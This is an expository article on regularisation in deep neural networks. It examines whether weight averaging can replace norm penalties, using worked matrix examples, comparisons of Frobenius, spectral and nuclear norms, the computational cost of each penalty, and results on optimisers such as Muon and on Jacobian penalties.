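# Implicit and explicit regularisation in deep networks: can weight averaging replace norm penalties?

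## Penalties, training procedures and what makes a network's function simple

In machine learning, regularisation refers to measures that keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A deep neural network computes its output through a stack of layers, which often contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. With so many weights, a network can match its training examples exactly and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Engineers can guard against overfitting by adding a penalty on complicated solutions to the quantity that training minimises. Or they can leave that quantity alone and change how training runs, for example by stopping early or by keeping an average of many sets of weights instead of the last set.

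Chen and Lee (2022), in *Meta-free few-shot learning via representation learning with weight averaging*, claimed that averaging the weights late in training leads a network to learn simple, low-rank features, and can therefore replace penalties on matrix norms. They argued that averaging adds little computation and avoids having to choose a penalty strength. Their claim is hard to test until "simple", "norm" and "replace" are clearly defined.

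### Changing the loss and changing the training

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers on the training set. Write it L(w), where w is the list of all the weights. The usual way to lower it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step SGD draws a mini-batch B, a small random group of training examples, works out the direction in which the loss on that group falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way along it:

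w_new = w_old − η ∇L_B(w_old)

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Every mini-batch is a different sample, so the steps scatter around the direction the whole training set would give.

Explicit regularisation changes what SGD minimises from the loss L(w) to L(w) + λR(w). The penalty R is larger for more complicated solutions, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss. A hard constraint on the weights, such as a maximum norm, is also explicit regularisation. The best-known penalty is the sum of the squared weights. For plain SGD, this amounts to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

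Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure and remains when λ is zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, traces it to the algorithm, the starting point, the way the weights enter the model and the path that training follows, and warns that it does not guarantee good results on new data. Oliveira and Savazzi (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations*, note that explicit and implicit regularisation can lead to different solutions to the same learning problem.

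According to *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017), older work on neural networks used "regularisation" only for penalty terms, while later authors applied it to nearly anything meant to improve test results, including changes to the data and the architecture.

The idea that training itself might regularise a network came from puzzling experimental results. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports that networks kept improving on test data as their size increased well beyond the point where they fitted the training set perfectly, even with five percent of the labels randomised and no penalty. The paper suggests that the optimisation itself provided some regularisation.

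In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With random labels, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance. With the true labels and no data augmentation, the same architecture scored 85.75% on the test set without weight decay and 86.03% with it. The network had ample capacity to memorise noise, yet it still generalised well when the labels were real, and the weight-decay penalty added only 0.28 points to its accuracy. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

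*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a problem for the classical account. If the architecture could express only simple functions, its training error on random labels would have been high, but it was not. Still, the experiment is weaker evidence for SGD than people sometimes claim. It compares training with and without weight decay, so it provides little evidence about penalties on other norms. Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD picks small-norm solutions in linear models, but they left open which solutions it picks in deep networks.

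### Singular values, rank and three norms

A two-by-two matrix maps each point of the plane to another point. It maps the circle of radius one around the origin to an ellipse, or in degenerate cases to a line segment or a single point. The singular values of the matrix are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches the plane along its principal directions. Larger matrices do the same in more dimensions.

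The matrix diag(3,1), which has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, triples the first coordinate of a point and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so diag(3,1) has rank 2. The matrix diag(3,0) flattens the plane onto a line and has rank 1. A layer whose weight matrix has low rank passes on only a few independent combinations of its inputs, and in that sense it is simple.

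A norm combines a matrix's singular values into one number that measures its size. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) describes the three norms relevant here. The table gives their values for diag(3, 1) and for diag(√10, 0), which stretches vectors in only one direction.

| Quantity | How to get it from the singular values | diag(3,1) | diag(√10, 0) |
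|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of their squares | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Spectral norm | the largest | 3 | 3.16 |
| Nuclear norm | their sum | 4 | 3.16 |
| Rank | how many are not zero | 2 | 1 |

The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the sum-of-squares penalty is a squared Frobenius penalty. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

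The two columns show why a proposed substitute for a norm penalty needs to specify which norm. The matrices have the same Frobenius norm, but diag(3,1) has the smaller spectral norm and the larger nuclear norm. In this example, perfectly imitating a Frobenius penalty would not make a training procedure favour the matrix of lower rank. The norms do constrain one another. For a matrix of rank r, the spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most the nuclear norm, which is at most √r times the Frobenius norm. For diag(3,1), these four values are 3, 3.16, 4 and 4.47, but the gaps can be wide when the rank is in the hundreds.

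The nuclear norm can stand in for rank, which is hard to minimise directly. Rank jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives no gradient to follow. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on large instances. The nuclear norm is convex, meaning that its value midway between two matrices never exceeds the average of its values at the two. For matrices whose spectral norm is at most one, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds rank. Recht and his co-authors proved that for some families of linear equations, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one of lowest rank. Their theorem does not cover fitting a deep network, where the nuclear norm is a sensible heuristic.

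Another defect of rank is that it counts tiny singular values the same as large ones. The matrix diag(3, 0.001) has rank 2, though for most purposes it has one direction. Chen and Lee point out that noise in the gradients and rounding errors can give every matrix in a trained network full rank. The usual remedy is a graded count called effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli (2007) defined in *The Effective Rank*. Each singular value is divided by the sum of them all, giving shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. The entropy of these shares, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is high when they are even and zero when one share is 1. The effective rank is e raised to this entropy. For diag(3, 1) the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562, and the effective rank is about 1.75. For diag(3, 0.001) the effective rank is 1.003.

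Effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it does not change when the matrix is multiplied by a nonzero constant. For example, diag(30,10) has ten times the norms of diag(3,1) but the same effective rank. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor therefore lowers all three norms without changing the effective rank.

Chen and Lee use the same name for a different formula, −Σ σ̄ₖ log σ̄ₖ, where σ̄ₖ is the kth singular value divided by the largest one instead of by the sum. This gives about 0.37 for diag(3,1), but zero both for a matrix with one nonzero singular value and for a matrix with two equal ones. The result can therefore mislead unless one also looks at how the singular values decay.

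### Weights, Jacobian and features

A norm or a rank always belongs to some particular matrix, and a network offers at least three candidates. There are the weight matrices, one per layer, on which most norm penalties act. There is the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at one input, which describes how the output moves when the input moves slightly. And there is the feature matrix, which has a row for each example in a dataset and a column for each unit of a chosen layer. Chen and Lee's low-rank claim is about the feature matrix of the last hidden layer. (A Jacobian does appear in their argument, but it contains derivatives with respect to the weights, and is a different object.)

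A toy network is enough to distinguish the three. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and computes f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. W₁ is diag(3,1), and W₂ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

For the inputs (1,1), (2,2) and (4,4), the hidden features are (3,1), (6,2) and (12,4). These are all multiples of (3,1), so the feature matrix has rank 1, although the weight matrices and the Jacobian at each of these points have rank 2. For the inputs (1,−1) and (−1,1), ReLU sets one hidden unit to zero each time, and the features are (3,0) and (0,1). The feature matrix is then diag(3,1), which has rank 2, while the Jacobian has rank 1 at both points. The weights are the same in both cases, so low rank in the features can reflect the data as much as the network.

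Norms of weights are even less tied to the function. If W₁ is multiplied by 10 and W₂ is divided by 10, the network still computes the same function, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. Its Jacobian is also unchanged at every input. Yet the Frobenius norm of W₁ rises from 3.16 to 31.6, and the sum of all squared weights rises from 12 to about 1,000. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the same identity for networks with biases (constants added in each layer), where the first layer's biases must be scaled along with its weights, and notes that it holds for any two adjacent layers of a ReLU network, however deep.

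This change doesn't affect effective rank, which ignores overall scale, but rescaling a single hidden unit does. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. In the toy network, tripling the second unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three turns W₁ into diag(3,3) and raises its effective rank from 1.75 to 2. The features at (1,−1) and (−1,1) change in the same way, although the network still computes the same function.

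The Jacobian is not necessarily all that matters. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable in a complexity measure but not required, partly because rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. Features also matter in their own right when someone intends to reuse them. Chen and Lee work on few-shot learning, where a model has to learn a new task from a handful of examples. They replace the network's top layer with a new one fitted to the features, with a penalty on the new layer's weights, so the relative scale of the features can affect the result.

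Chen and Lee's explanation of averaging relies on flatness, which has the same problem. A flat minimum is a low-loss point where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) credits Dinh and colleagues with showing in 2017 that rescaling also changes measures of sharpness.

### What "replace" could mean

In the strictest sense, averaging replaces a penalty only if both arrive at the same solution. Some training procedures do match penalties in this way in simple models. Zhao works through linear equations with more unknowns than equations. A small example is x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, which has infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent in tiny steps from (0,0) can move only along the direction (1,2), and it stops at the point (1,2), the solution closest to the origin. Adding a ridge penalty, (λ/2)(x₁² + x₂²), to the loss ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 5)² puts the minimum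 at (1,2) multiplied by 5/(5+λ), which tends to the same point as λ goes to zero.

The match depends on how the unknowns are parametrised. If we write each unknown as a square and train the square roots from very small positive values, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum among the non-negative solutions, even though the equation and the loss have not changed.

For deep networks, where such algebra is rarely available, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose an empirical test in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. The test is to estimate the penalty that a training procedure resembles, retrain with that penalty instead of the procedure, and check whether this produces the same weights. Given the rescaling example, requiring the same function seems fairer than requiring the same weights.

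On a second, weaker reading, replacing a penalty only means matching its test accuracy, which is enough for many engineers. The two Inception networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels nearly meet this standard, with 86.03% accuracy with weight decay and 85.75% without it, but these scores don't show whether the networks make the same mistakes. The comparison also depends on how carefully someone tuned the penalty, since averaging can easily match a penalty of badly chosen strength.

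One might also want weight averaging to give the same guarantee. In the toy network, the spectral norms of the two layers are 3 and 1, and ReLU never moves two points further apart, so shifting the input by 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.3. A constraint on the spectral norms fixes such a bound before training begins. For an averaged network, one can compute the bound after training. By convexity, the norm of an average of matrices never exceeds the average of their norms, but the average can still have a large norm if SGD passes only through weights with large norms.

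## Norm penalties on weight matrices and their cost

Chen and Lee agree that explicit penalties can also produce simple functions and low-rank features, but object that some of these penalties take a lot of computation or do not fit standard SGD training. Whether they are right depends on the norm. Penalising the Frobenius norm adds almost no computation, and penalising the spectral norm adds very little. For a long time, penalising the nuclear norm, the one of the three that favours low rank, did require a lot of computation.

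### Three penalties on one small problem

Suppose that training without a penalty would bring a weight matrix to D = diag(3,1). A penalty R of strength λ changes the target to the matrix X that minimises

½‖X − D‖²_F + λR(X)

The first term, half the squared distance between X and D, stands in for the training loss. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, treat ordinary weight decay as approximately solving this problem at every training step. The optimiser first moves the weights to lower the loss, and the penalty then pulls the result towards a simpler matrix nearby.

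All three norms depend only on singular values, so the best X keeps the directions along which D stretches and changes only the amount of stretching. It remains to find the non-negative numbers a and b in X = diag(a,b) that minimise ½(a − 3)² + ½(b − 1)² plus the penalty, with λ = 1.

Suppose we approximate Y = diag(3, 1) with X = diag(a, b) by minimising ½‖X − Y‖² plus λ times half the squared Frobenius norm of X, which is ½(a² + b²). With λ = 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives (a − 3) + a = 0 and (b − 1) + b = 0, so X = diag(1.5, 0.5). In general, this penalty divides every singular value of Y by 1 + λ, so no nonzero singular value reaches zero, however large λ is.

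The spectral norm is a as long as a is larger than b. At λ = 1, the optimal a satisfies (a − 3) + 1 = 0, so a = 2. The penalty does not involve b, which stays at 1, and X = diag(2,1). At λ = 2 both singular values equal 1. As λ increases further, they stay equal and shrink, reaching zero at λ = 4. The spectral penalty does not produce a rank-1 matrix here at any strength.

The nuclear norm is a + b, and again a = 2. The slope of ½(b − 1)² + b is b, so for b ≥ 0 the minimum is at b = 0 and X = diag(2, 0). This penalty subtracts λ from each singular value, stopping at zero, so it lowers the rank only if λ is at least the smallest singular value. With λ = 0.5, the answer would be diag(2.5, 0.5), which still has rank 2.

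The table also lists the gradient of each penalty. The gradients are written using the decomposition of any matrix W into a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where W maps the unit vector vₖ to the unit vector uₖ multiplied by the singular value σₖ.

| Penalty | Gradient at W | Solution for diag(3,1) | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared Frobenius norm | W | diag(1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.75 |
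| Spectral norm | u₁v₁ᵀ | diag(2,1) | 2 | 1.89 |
| Nuclear norm | sum of all uₖvₖᵀ | diag(2,0) | 1 | 1 |

The Frobenius penalty leaves the effective rank of diag(3,1) at 1.75, and the nuclear penalty lowers it. The spectral penalty raises it, because shrinking only the largest singular value gives the other a larger share of the total. If averaging lowers effective rank, it resembles a nuclear penalty and has the opposite effect to a spectral one.

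### What each penalty costs per step

The gradient of the Frobenius penalty is the weight matrix itself, so applying the penalty at each step only requires multiplying every weight by a number slightly below one. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is about 17 million multiplications.

The spectral penalty requires computing the top singular value σ₁ and its left and right singular vectors, u₁ and v₁. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalised half the squared spectral norm of each layer, whose gradient is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. (On the small problem above, this version gives diag(1.5, 1).) They found σ₁, u₁ and v₁ by power iteration, which starts from a random vector v and repeatedly computes u = Wv, then replaces v with Wᵀu. Each round multiplies the component of v along the kth right singular vector vₖ by σₖ², so the direction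 with the largest singular value soon dominates.

With W = diag(3,1) and v = (1,1), the first round gives u = (3,1) and a new v of (9,1). The length of the new v divided by the length of u estimates σ₁, here as 2.86. A second round gives 2.998, close to the true value of 3. The algorithm then adds λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ to the gradient of the loss and keeps v as the starting point for the next SGD step. Because the weights barely change between steps, the old v is already nearly correct, and Yoshida and Miyato found that one round per step was enough.

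One round of power iteration takes two matrix-vector products, or about 67 million additions and multiplications for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. A full singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds every singular value and direction, takes far more computation. *Efficient GPU-Centered Singular Value Decomposition Using the Divide-and-Conquer Method* (2025) puts just one of its stages at about 8n³/3 operations for an n by n matrix, though shortcuts can reduce the number. For n = 4096, that is 183 billion operations, about 2,700 times as many as one round. An SVD is also poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs). *Performant Unified GPU Kernels for Portable Singular Value Computation* (2025) reports that one part of the factorisation remains a serial bottleneck even after reorganisation.

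Yoshida and Miyato tested the spectral penalty on four combinations of network and image dataset. With mini-batches of 4,096 examples, it gave the best test accuracy in all four. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, reached 69.7% with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with no penalty. With mini-batches of 64, the same network reached 70.9% with the spectral penalty and 71.8% with weight decay. The spectral penalty therefore helped most where SGD was least noisy, which is consistent with the idea that SGD noise also regularises.

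The nuclear norm is harder to penalise because its gradient involves every singular direction. Until recently, this required an SVD of each weight matrix at each step. We can avoid the SVD by computing the sum of all uₖvₖᵀ, called the polar factor, without finding the individual vectors. The polar factor is W with every nonzero singular value replaced by 1, and repeated matrix multiplication can approximate it. For example, replacing W with 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Dividing diag(3,1) by its Frobenius norm gives singular values of 0.949 and 0.316, and five rounds of the formula bring them to 1.000 and 0.997.

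*SLORR* (González-Martínez and Liu, 2026) uses six rounds of a faster-converging formula. Each round takes 4P²Q + 2P³ operations for a matrix whose shorter side is P and longer side is Q. For our 4096 by 4096 matrix, the six rounds take about 2.5 trillion operations, many more than the SVD stage above, but they are all matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. The nuclear-norm version and a close variant lengthened the training of ViT-L/16, a large image classifier, by about 5.5%, while a competing method that ran an SVD every five steps tripled the training time. In language models with 135 and 560 million weights, the variant added less than 1%. The computation needed for the penalty doesn't depend on mini-batch size, so its share of the total falls as batches grow.

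Chen and Lee's objection that norm penalties take too much computation was therefore fair for the nuclear norm in 2022, but it is much weaker now, and it never applied to the other two norms.

Andriianov and colleagues turned the nuclear norm into a form of weight decay that subtracts a small multiple of each weight matrix's polar factor after each step. In a LLaMA-style language model with 257 million weights, it cut the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17, while the loss on held-out text rose by 1.10%. A 500-million-weight model trained this way could be compressed 1.89 times with at most a 4% increase in loss, compared with 1.14 times after standard weight decay. When 60% of the labels in small training sets were replaced with random ones, accuracy on clean test data was higher than with standard weight decay, by up to 17.8 points on handwritten digits and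 up to 4.6 points on text classification. Those gains are for the final weights after a fixed number of epochs, so early stopping might have achieved some of them.

The approximation subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so a very small one can overshoot zero and change sign, whereas the exact solution sets it to zero. This did no harm in a direct comparison on a 124-million-weight model, where exact thresholding with a full SVD gave nearly the same effective rank and a slightly worse loss. The timing of the penalty mattered more. When Andriianov and colleagues added it only in a short fine-tuning stage after normal training, it needed a much larger λ and raised the loss considerably more at the same rank.

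A nuclear-norm penalty can also act on features instead of weights, which is closer to Chen and Lee's claim. *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023) applied one to the features of image classifiers and improved their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. It improved on baselines including SWAD, a weight-averaging method, so averaging alone did not reach the best accuracy in that paper.

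### When weight decay becomes a nuclear-norm penalty

There is a much older way to penalise the nuclear norm without an SVD. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, credit it to Rennie and Srebro (2005). For any matrix A,

‖A‖_* = min ½(‖U‖²_F + ‖V‖²_F), over all U and V with UVᵀ = A

Here ‖A‖_* is the nuclear norm, and U and V are any two factors with enough columns to form A. For A = diag(3,1), the factors U = diag(3,1) and V = the identity matrix have squared Frobenius norms of 10 and 2, and half their sum is 6. The even split, with both factors equal to diag(√3, 1), gives 4 and 4, and half their sum is 4, which equals ‖A‖_*.

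However a matrix is split into factors UVᵀ, half the sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms is at least the nuclear norm of the matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the nuclear norm is at most ‖U‖_F times ‖V‖_F, and a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The even split, which gives each factor the square root of every singular value, attains this lower bound.

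Now consider two linear layers in a row, with nothing nonlinear between them. The network's output depends only on the product of their matrices, so the loss does too. Weight decay penalises the factors, and among all the ways to write the same product it favours the cheapest, which costs exactly the nuclear norm of the product. If we replace X by UVᵀ in the small problem above and apply half the squared Frobenius penalty to U and V, the solution is no longer diag(1.5, 0.5). It is diag(2,0). Writing the matrix as a product turns a penalty that never lowers rank into one that does. (Scarvelis and Solomon extend the identity to penalties on a network's input-output Jacobian.)

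*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed this effect in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers compute scores that set how much each piece of text draws on the others. These scores depend on the product of a "key" matrix and a "query" matrix, with no nonlinearity between them. A "value" matrix and a projection matrix are also multiplied directly. The paper proved that local minima of the loss with a squared Frobenius penalty on two such factors correspond to local minima of the loss with a nuclear penalty on their product. Under gradient descent in infinitely small steps, the gap between the two penalties also shrinks exponentially as long as the factors stay bounded, so weight decay starts to favour low rank well before training converges.

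They then trained language models with 125 million weights and varied the weight decay. More decay in the attention layers lowered their rank, measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. The effect on quality was small. With the other layers' decay fixed at 0.25, raising the attention layers' decay from 0 to 0.1 improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 11.63 to 11.52, and raising it further to 0.25 worsened perplexity to 11.58. In the published weights of LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion weights, the Frobenius penalty and the nuclear norm almost coincided across the attention layers, as the theory predicts.

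However, the usual amount of weight decay may be too weak for this reduction in rank to matter much. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that more weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices in OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, but the matrices stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay of 0.1.

This complicates any test of Chen and Lee's claim. If a network multiplies matrices directly and is trained with weight decay, the decay may cause any low rank in their products. An experiment can show that averaging lowers the rank only if it compares averaged and unaveraged weights under the same decay.

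### Margin bounds and stable rank

Chen and Lee cite three theoretical works to support norm penalties. Two of them, by Bartlett and colleagues (2017) and Neyshabur and colleagues (2018), prove upper limits on a network's test error. These limits depend on the margin, the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. A large margin suggests that small changes to the network or its input would not change its prediction.

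Margins mean little on their own, since multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten and changes no prediction. They become informative when compared with the most the network could amplify a difference between two inputs, which for a ReLU network is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Both papers bound the test error by the share of training examples whose margin is below a threshold γ, plus a term that grows with the product of spectral norms and shrinks as γ or the number of examples rises.

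In the version by Neyshabur and colleagues, the second term also contains the sum, over layers, of

‖W‖²_F / ‖W‖²₂

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. This ratio is the stable rank. It is never larger than the ordinary rank, and like effective rank it ignores overall scale. For diag(3,1) it is 10/9, or about 1.11. The product of spectral norms, unlike the norm of a single layer, also survives rescaling between layers.

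The bound suggests lowering both quantities, and Sanyal and colleagues (2020) did so with stable rank normalisation. This procedure fixes a layer's largest singular value and scales down the others until the stable rank reaches a chosen target. For a target of 1.04, it would change diag(3, 1) to diag(3, 0.6), leaving the ordinary rank at 2.

Stable rank can also be a poor measure of how many directions matter. Andriianov and colleagues point out that it can stay near one when a single singular value is much larger than many others that are still active. In their language models, effective rank better predicted how far they could compress a matrix before its quality collapsed.

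The bounds have not explained well why deep networks generalise. They can be too large to be informative. Thirty layers with a spectral norm of 3 each give a product of about 200 trillion, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bounds also often fail to rank networks correctly, which even a very loose bound could do. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that such bounds can grow with the training set even though the test error falls. Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures across thousands of trained networks, and many of the norm-based ones predicted generalisation poorly or even correlated with it in the wrong direction.

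Lowering these norms therefore may not improve test accuracy, and weight averaging could improve accuracy without lowering them. The product of spectral norms is more useful as an upper bound on the network's sensitivity to its input.

### Optimisers that cap the spectral norm

Some recent optimisers control the spectral norm of each weight update without adding a penalty to the loss. The best known is Muon, which has become a strong competitor to AdamW, the standard optimiser for training language models. Muon replaces a running average of recent gradients with its polar factor, so every step has a spectral norm of about η, the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size.

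Adding weight decay of strength λ turns this into a cap. Each step first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds an update of norm η, so

‖W_new‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W_old‖₂ + η

If the old norm is at most 1/λ, so is the right-hand side, and the norm cannot grow past that value. If the norm starts above 1/λ, the excess is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that under certain conditions, including a suitably falling learning rate, Muon with weight decay converges to a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for minimising the loss subject to ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1/λ. In a deep network, such a point need not have the lowest loss that the constraint allows.

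On the small problem, the only such point for λ = 0.5 is diag(2,1), as with the spectral penalty. The squared Frobenius penalty at the same strength would give diag(2, 0.67). So weight decay can amount to a Frobenius penalty, a nuclear penalty or a spectral cap, depending on the optimiser and on whether the matrix is one factor of a product.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a related result by Sfyraki and Wang (2025), who showed that Muon with weight decay is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method. This method minimises a function inside a fixed region. At each step, it uses the current gradient to form a linear approximation of the function, finds the point in the region where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. For Muon, the region is the set of matrices whose spectral norm is below the cap.

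The cap on the spectral norms depends on weight decay. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) notes that without weight decay these norms drift upwards during training under Muon, and traces the drift to growth in the magnitude of the matrices' rows. Chen, Li and Liu call the cap implicit regularisation, and it does not appear in the loss. But an engineer still has to choose λ, so the tuning problem that Chen and Lee want to avoid remains.

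It doesn't obviously favour low rank either. Andriianov and colleagues trained with several optimisers at the same weight decay of 0.1, and Muon gave higher effective ranks than most of the others. This fits a constraint that cuts only the largest singular values. But Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), cited by González-Martínez and Liu, found models trained with Muon surprisingly easy to compress.

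In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of limiting weight norms during training to test how enforcing a Lipschitz bound affects accuracy. A network has a Lipschitz bound of K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with Muon and a cap on singular values reached about 45% accuracy with a bound of 15.2, while a network trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay reached the same accuracy with a bound of 7,618.8. The capped network also withstood larger deliberate distortions of its input.

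The results were much less favourable for a transformer with 145 million weights. With a bound of 10, it correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) in internet text, while an unconstrained baseline managed 39.4%. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text. A bound that large guarantees nothing in practice, but it is calculated by multiplying the worst cases for each layer, and the network seems to have stayed far from them. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. The constrained transformers also trained stably without the usual normalisation layers, whereas the same design without weight limits diverged.

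## Norm penalties on the input-output Jacobian and their cost

Bounds based on weight norms can be far too pessimistic, as the transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ showed. The alternative is to penalise the function itself, through its input-output Jacobian J(x). Near an input x,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x)ε

for any small change ε in the input. A Jacobian penalty adds λ times a norm of J(x), or its square, averaged over the training examples.

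The squared Frobenius norm measures the average response to small random changes in the input, and the spectral norm measures the response in the most sensitive direction. The nuclear norm favours a Jacobian of low rank. If J(x) has rank 5, the output near x depends, to first order, on only five directions of the input. Scarvelis and Solomon argue that this suits data such as photographs, which tend to lie near low-dimensional surfaces. A good model's output should change when the input moves along the surface, but not when it moves off it.

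Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network in a way that preserves its function changes its weight norms but not its Jacobian, so a Jacobian penalty can be reduced only by changing the function. Some theory also supports the penalty. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) bounds the gap between training and test error using the spectral norm of the Jacobian near the training examples. The bound does not grow with the network's depth or width, but it does grow with the complexity of the data. For data on a k-dimensional surface, the number of examples needed to keep the bound small rises exponentially with k, so the bound is unlikely to be tight for real images.

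### The cost of the direct method

The direct way to penalise the nuclear norm of J(x) is to compute the whole matrix, take its SVD, add up the singular values and differentiate through these steps. Scarvelis and Solomon illustrate the scale of this computation with a denoiser, a network that turns a noisy image into a clean one. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of 3 × 1024 × 1024 = 3,145,728 numbers, and the denoiser has that many inputs and outputs, so its Jacobian has about 9.9 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they take up nearly 40 TB for a single image at a single training step. One stage of the SVD requires 8n³/3 operations, where n is the number of inputs, and would take about 23 hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

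The Jacobian is much easier to compute for classifiers, because it has only one row per class. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients by working backwards from the output, yields one row per pass. A classifier therefore needs ten passes for ten classes, but 1,000 for the photo dataset ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Random projections for the Frobenius norm

Estimating the squared Frobenius norm requires neither the full Jacobian J nor an SVD. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw a random unit vector v, with one entry per output, and compute the scalar v·f(x). One backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the input, which is vJ. The squared length of vJ, multiplied by the number of outputs C, equals ‖J‖²_F on average.

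The toy network with W₁ = diag(3,1) has the Jacobian diag(3,1) at (1,1), with a squared Frobenius norm of 10. For v = (cos θ, sin θ), the squared length of vJ is 9cos²θ + sin²θ, which averages 5 over all angles, and twice that is 10. A single draw can give anything from 2 to 18, but the errors partly cancel within a mini-batch. With n draws for each of B examples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(nB). (The printed formula for the estimate omits the factor C, though the paper's algorithm includes it. With 1,000 classes, leaving it out weakens the penalty a thousandfold at the same λ.)

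A further backward pass then gives the gradient of the estimate with respect to the weights. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017), Drucker and LeCun introduced this kind of penalty in 1991 as "double backpropagation", but had to derive the gradients by hand and could only test it on small networks. With modern software, Hoffman and colleagues found that training with one draw per example took about 1.3 times as much computation as plain SGD for a small handwritten-digit classifier, and about twice as much for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. With mini-batches of 100, one draw gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

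On the MNIST handwritten digits, the unregularised network had a Jacobian norm of 32.9 and a test accuracy of 98.9%. The Jacobian penalty cut the norm to 1.1 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 99.0%. Weight decay, which adds almost no computation, cut the norm by 86% to 4.6, with an accuracy of 99.2%. The main reason to use the Jacobian penalty, which takes more computation, is therefore robustness to noise and to deliberate distortions of the input. The two penalties are not interchangeable, though. With only ten training examples per class, each reached an accuracy between 84% and 85%, while combining both with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reached 86.3%.

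In a single linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, and the Frobenius penalty is ordinary weight decay. Varga and colleagues point out that the Jacobian of a deeper ReLU network changes only when a unit switches on or off, so the penalty jumps at those points and gives the biases no gradient. They saw no training problems they could attribute to this.

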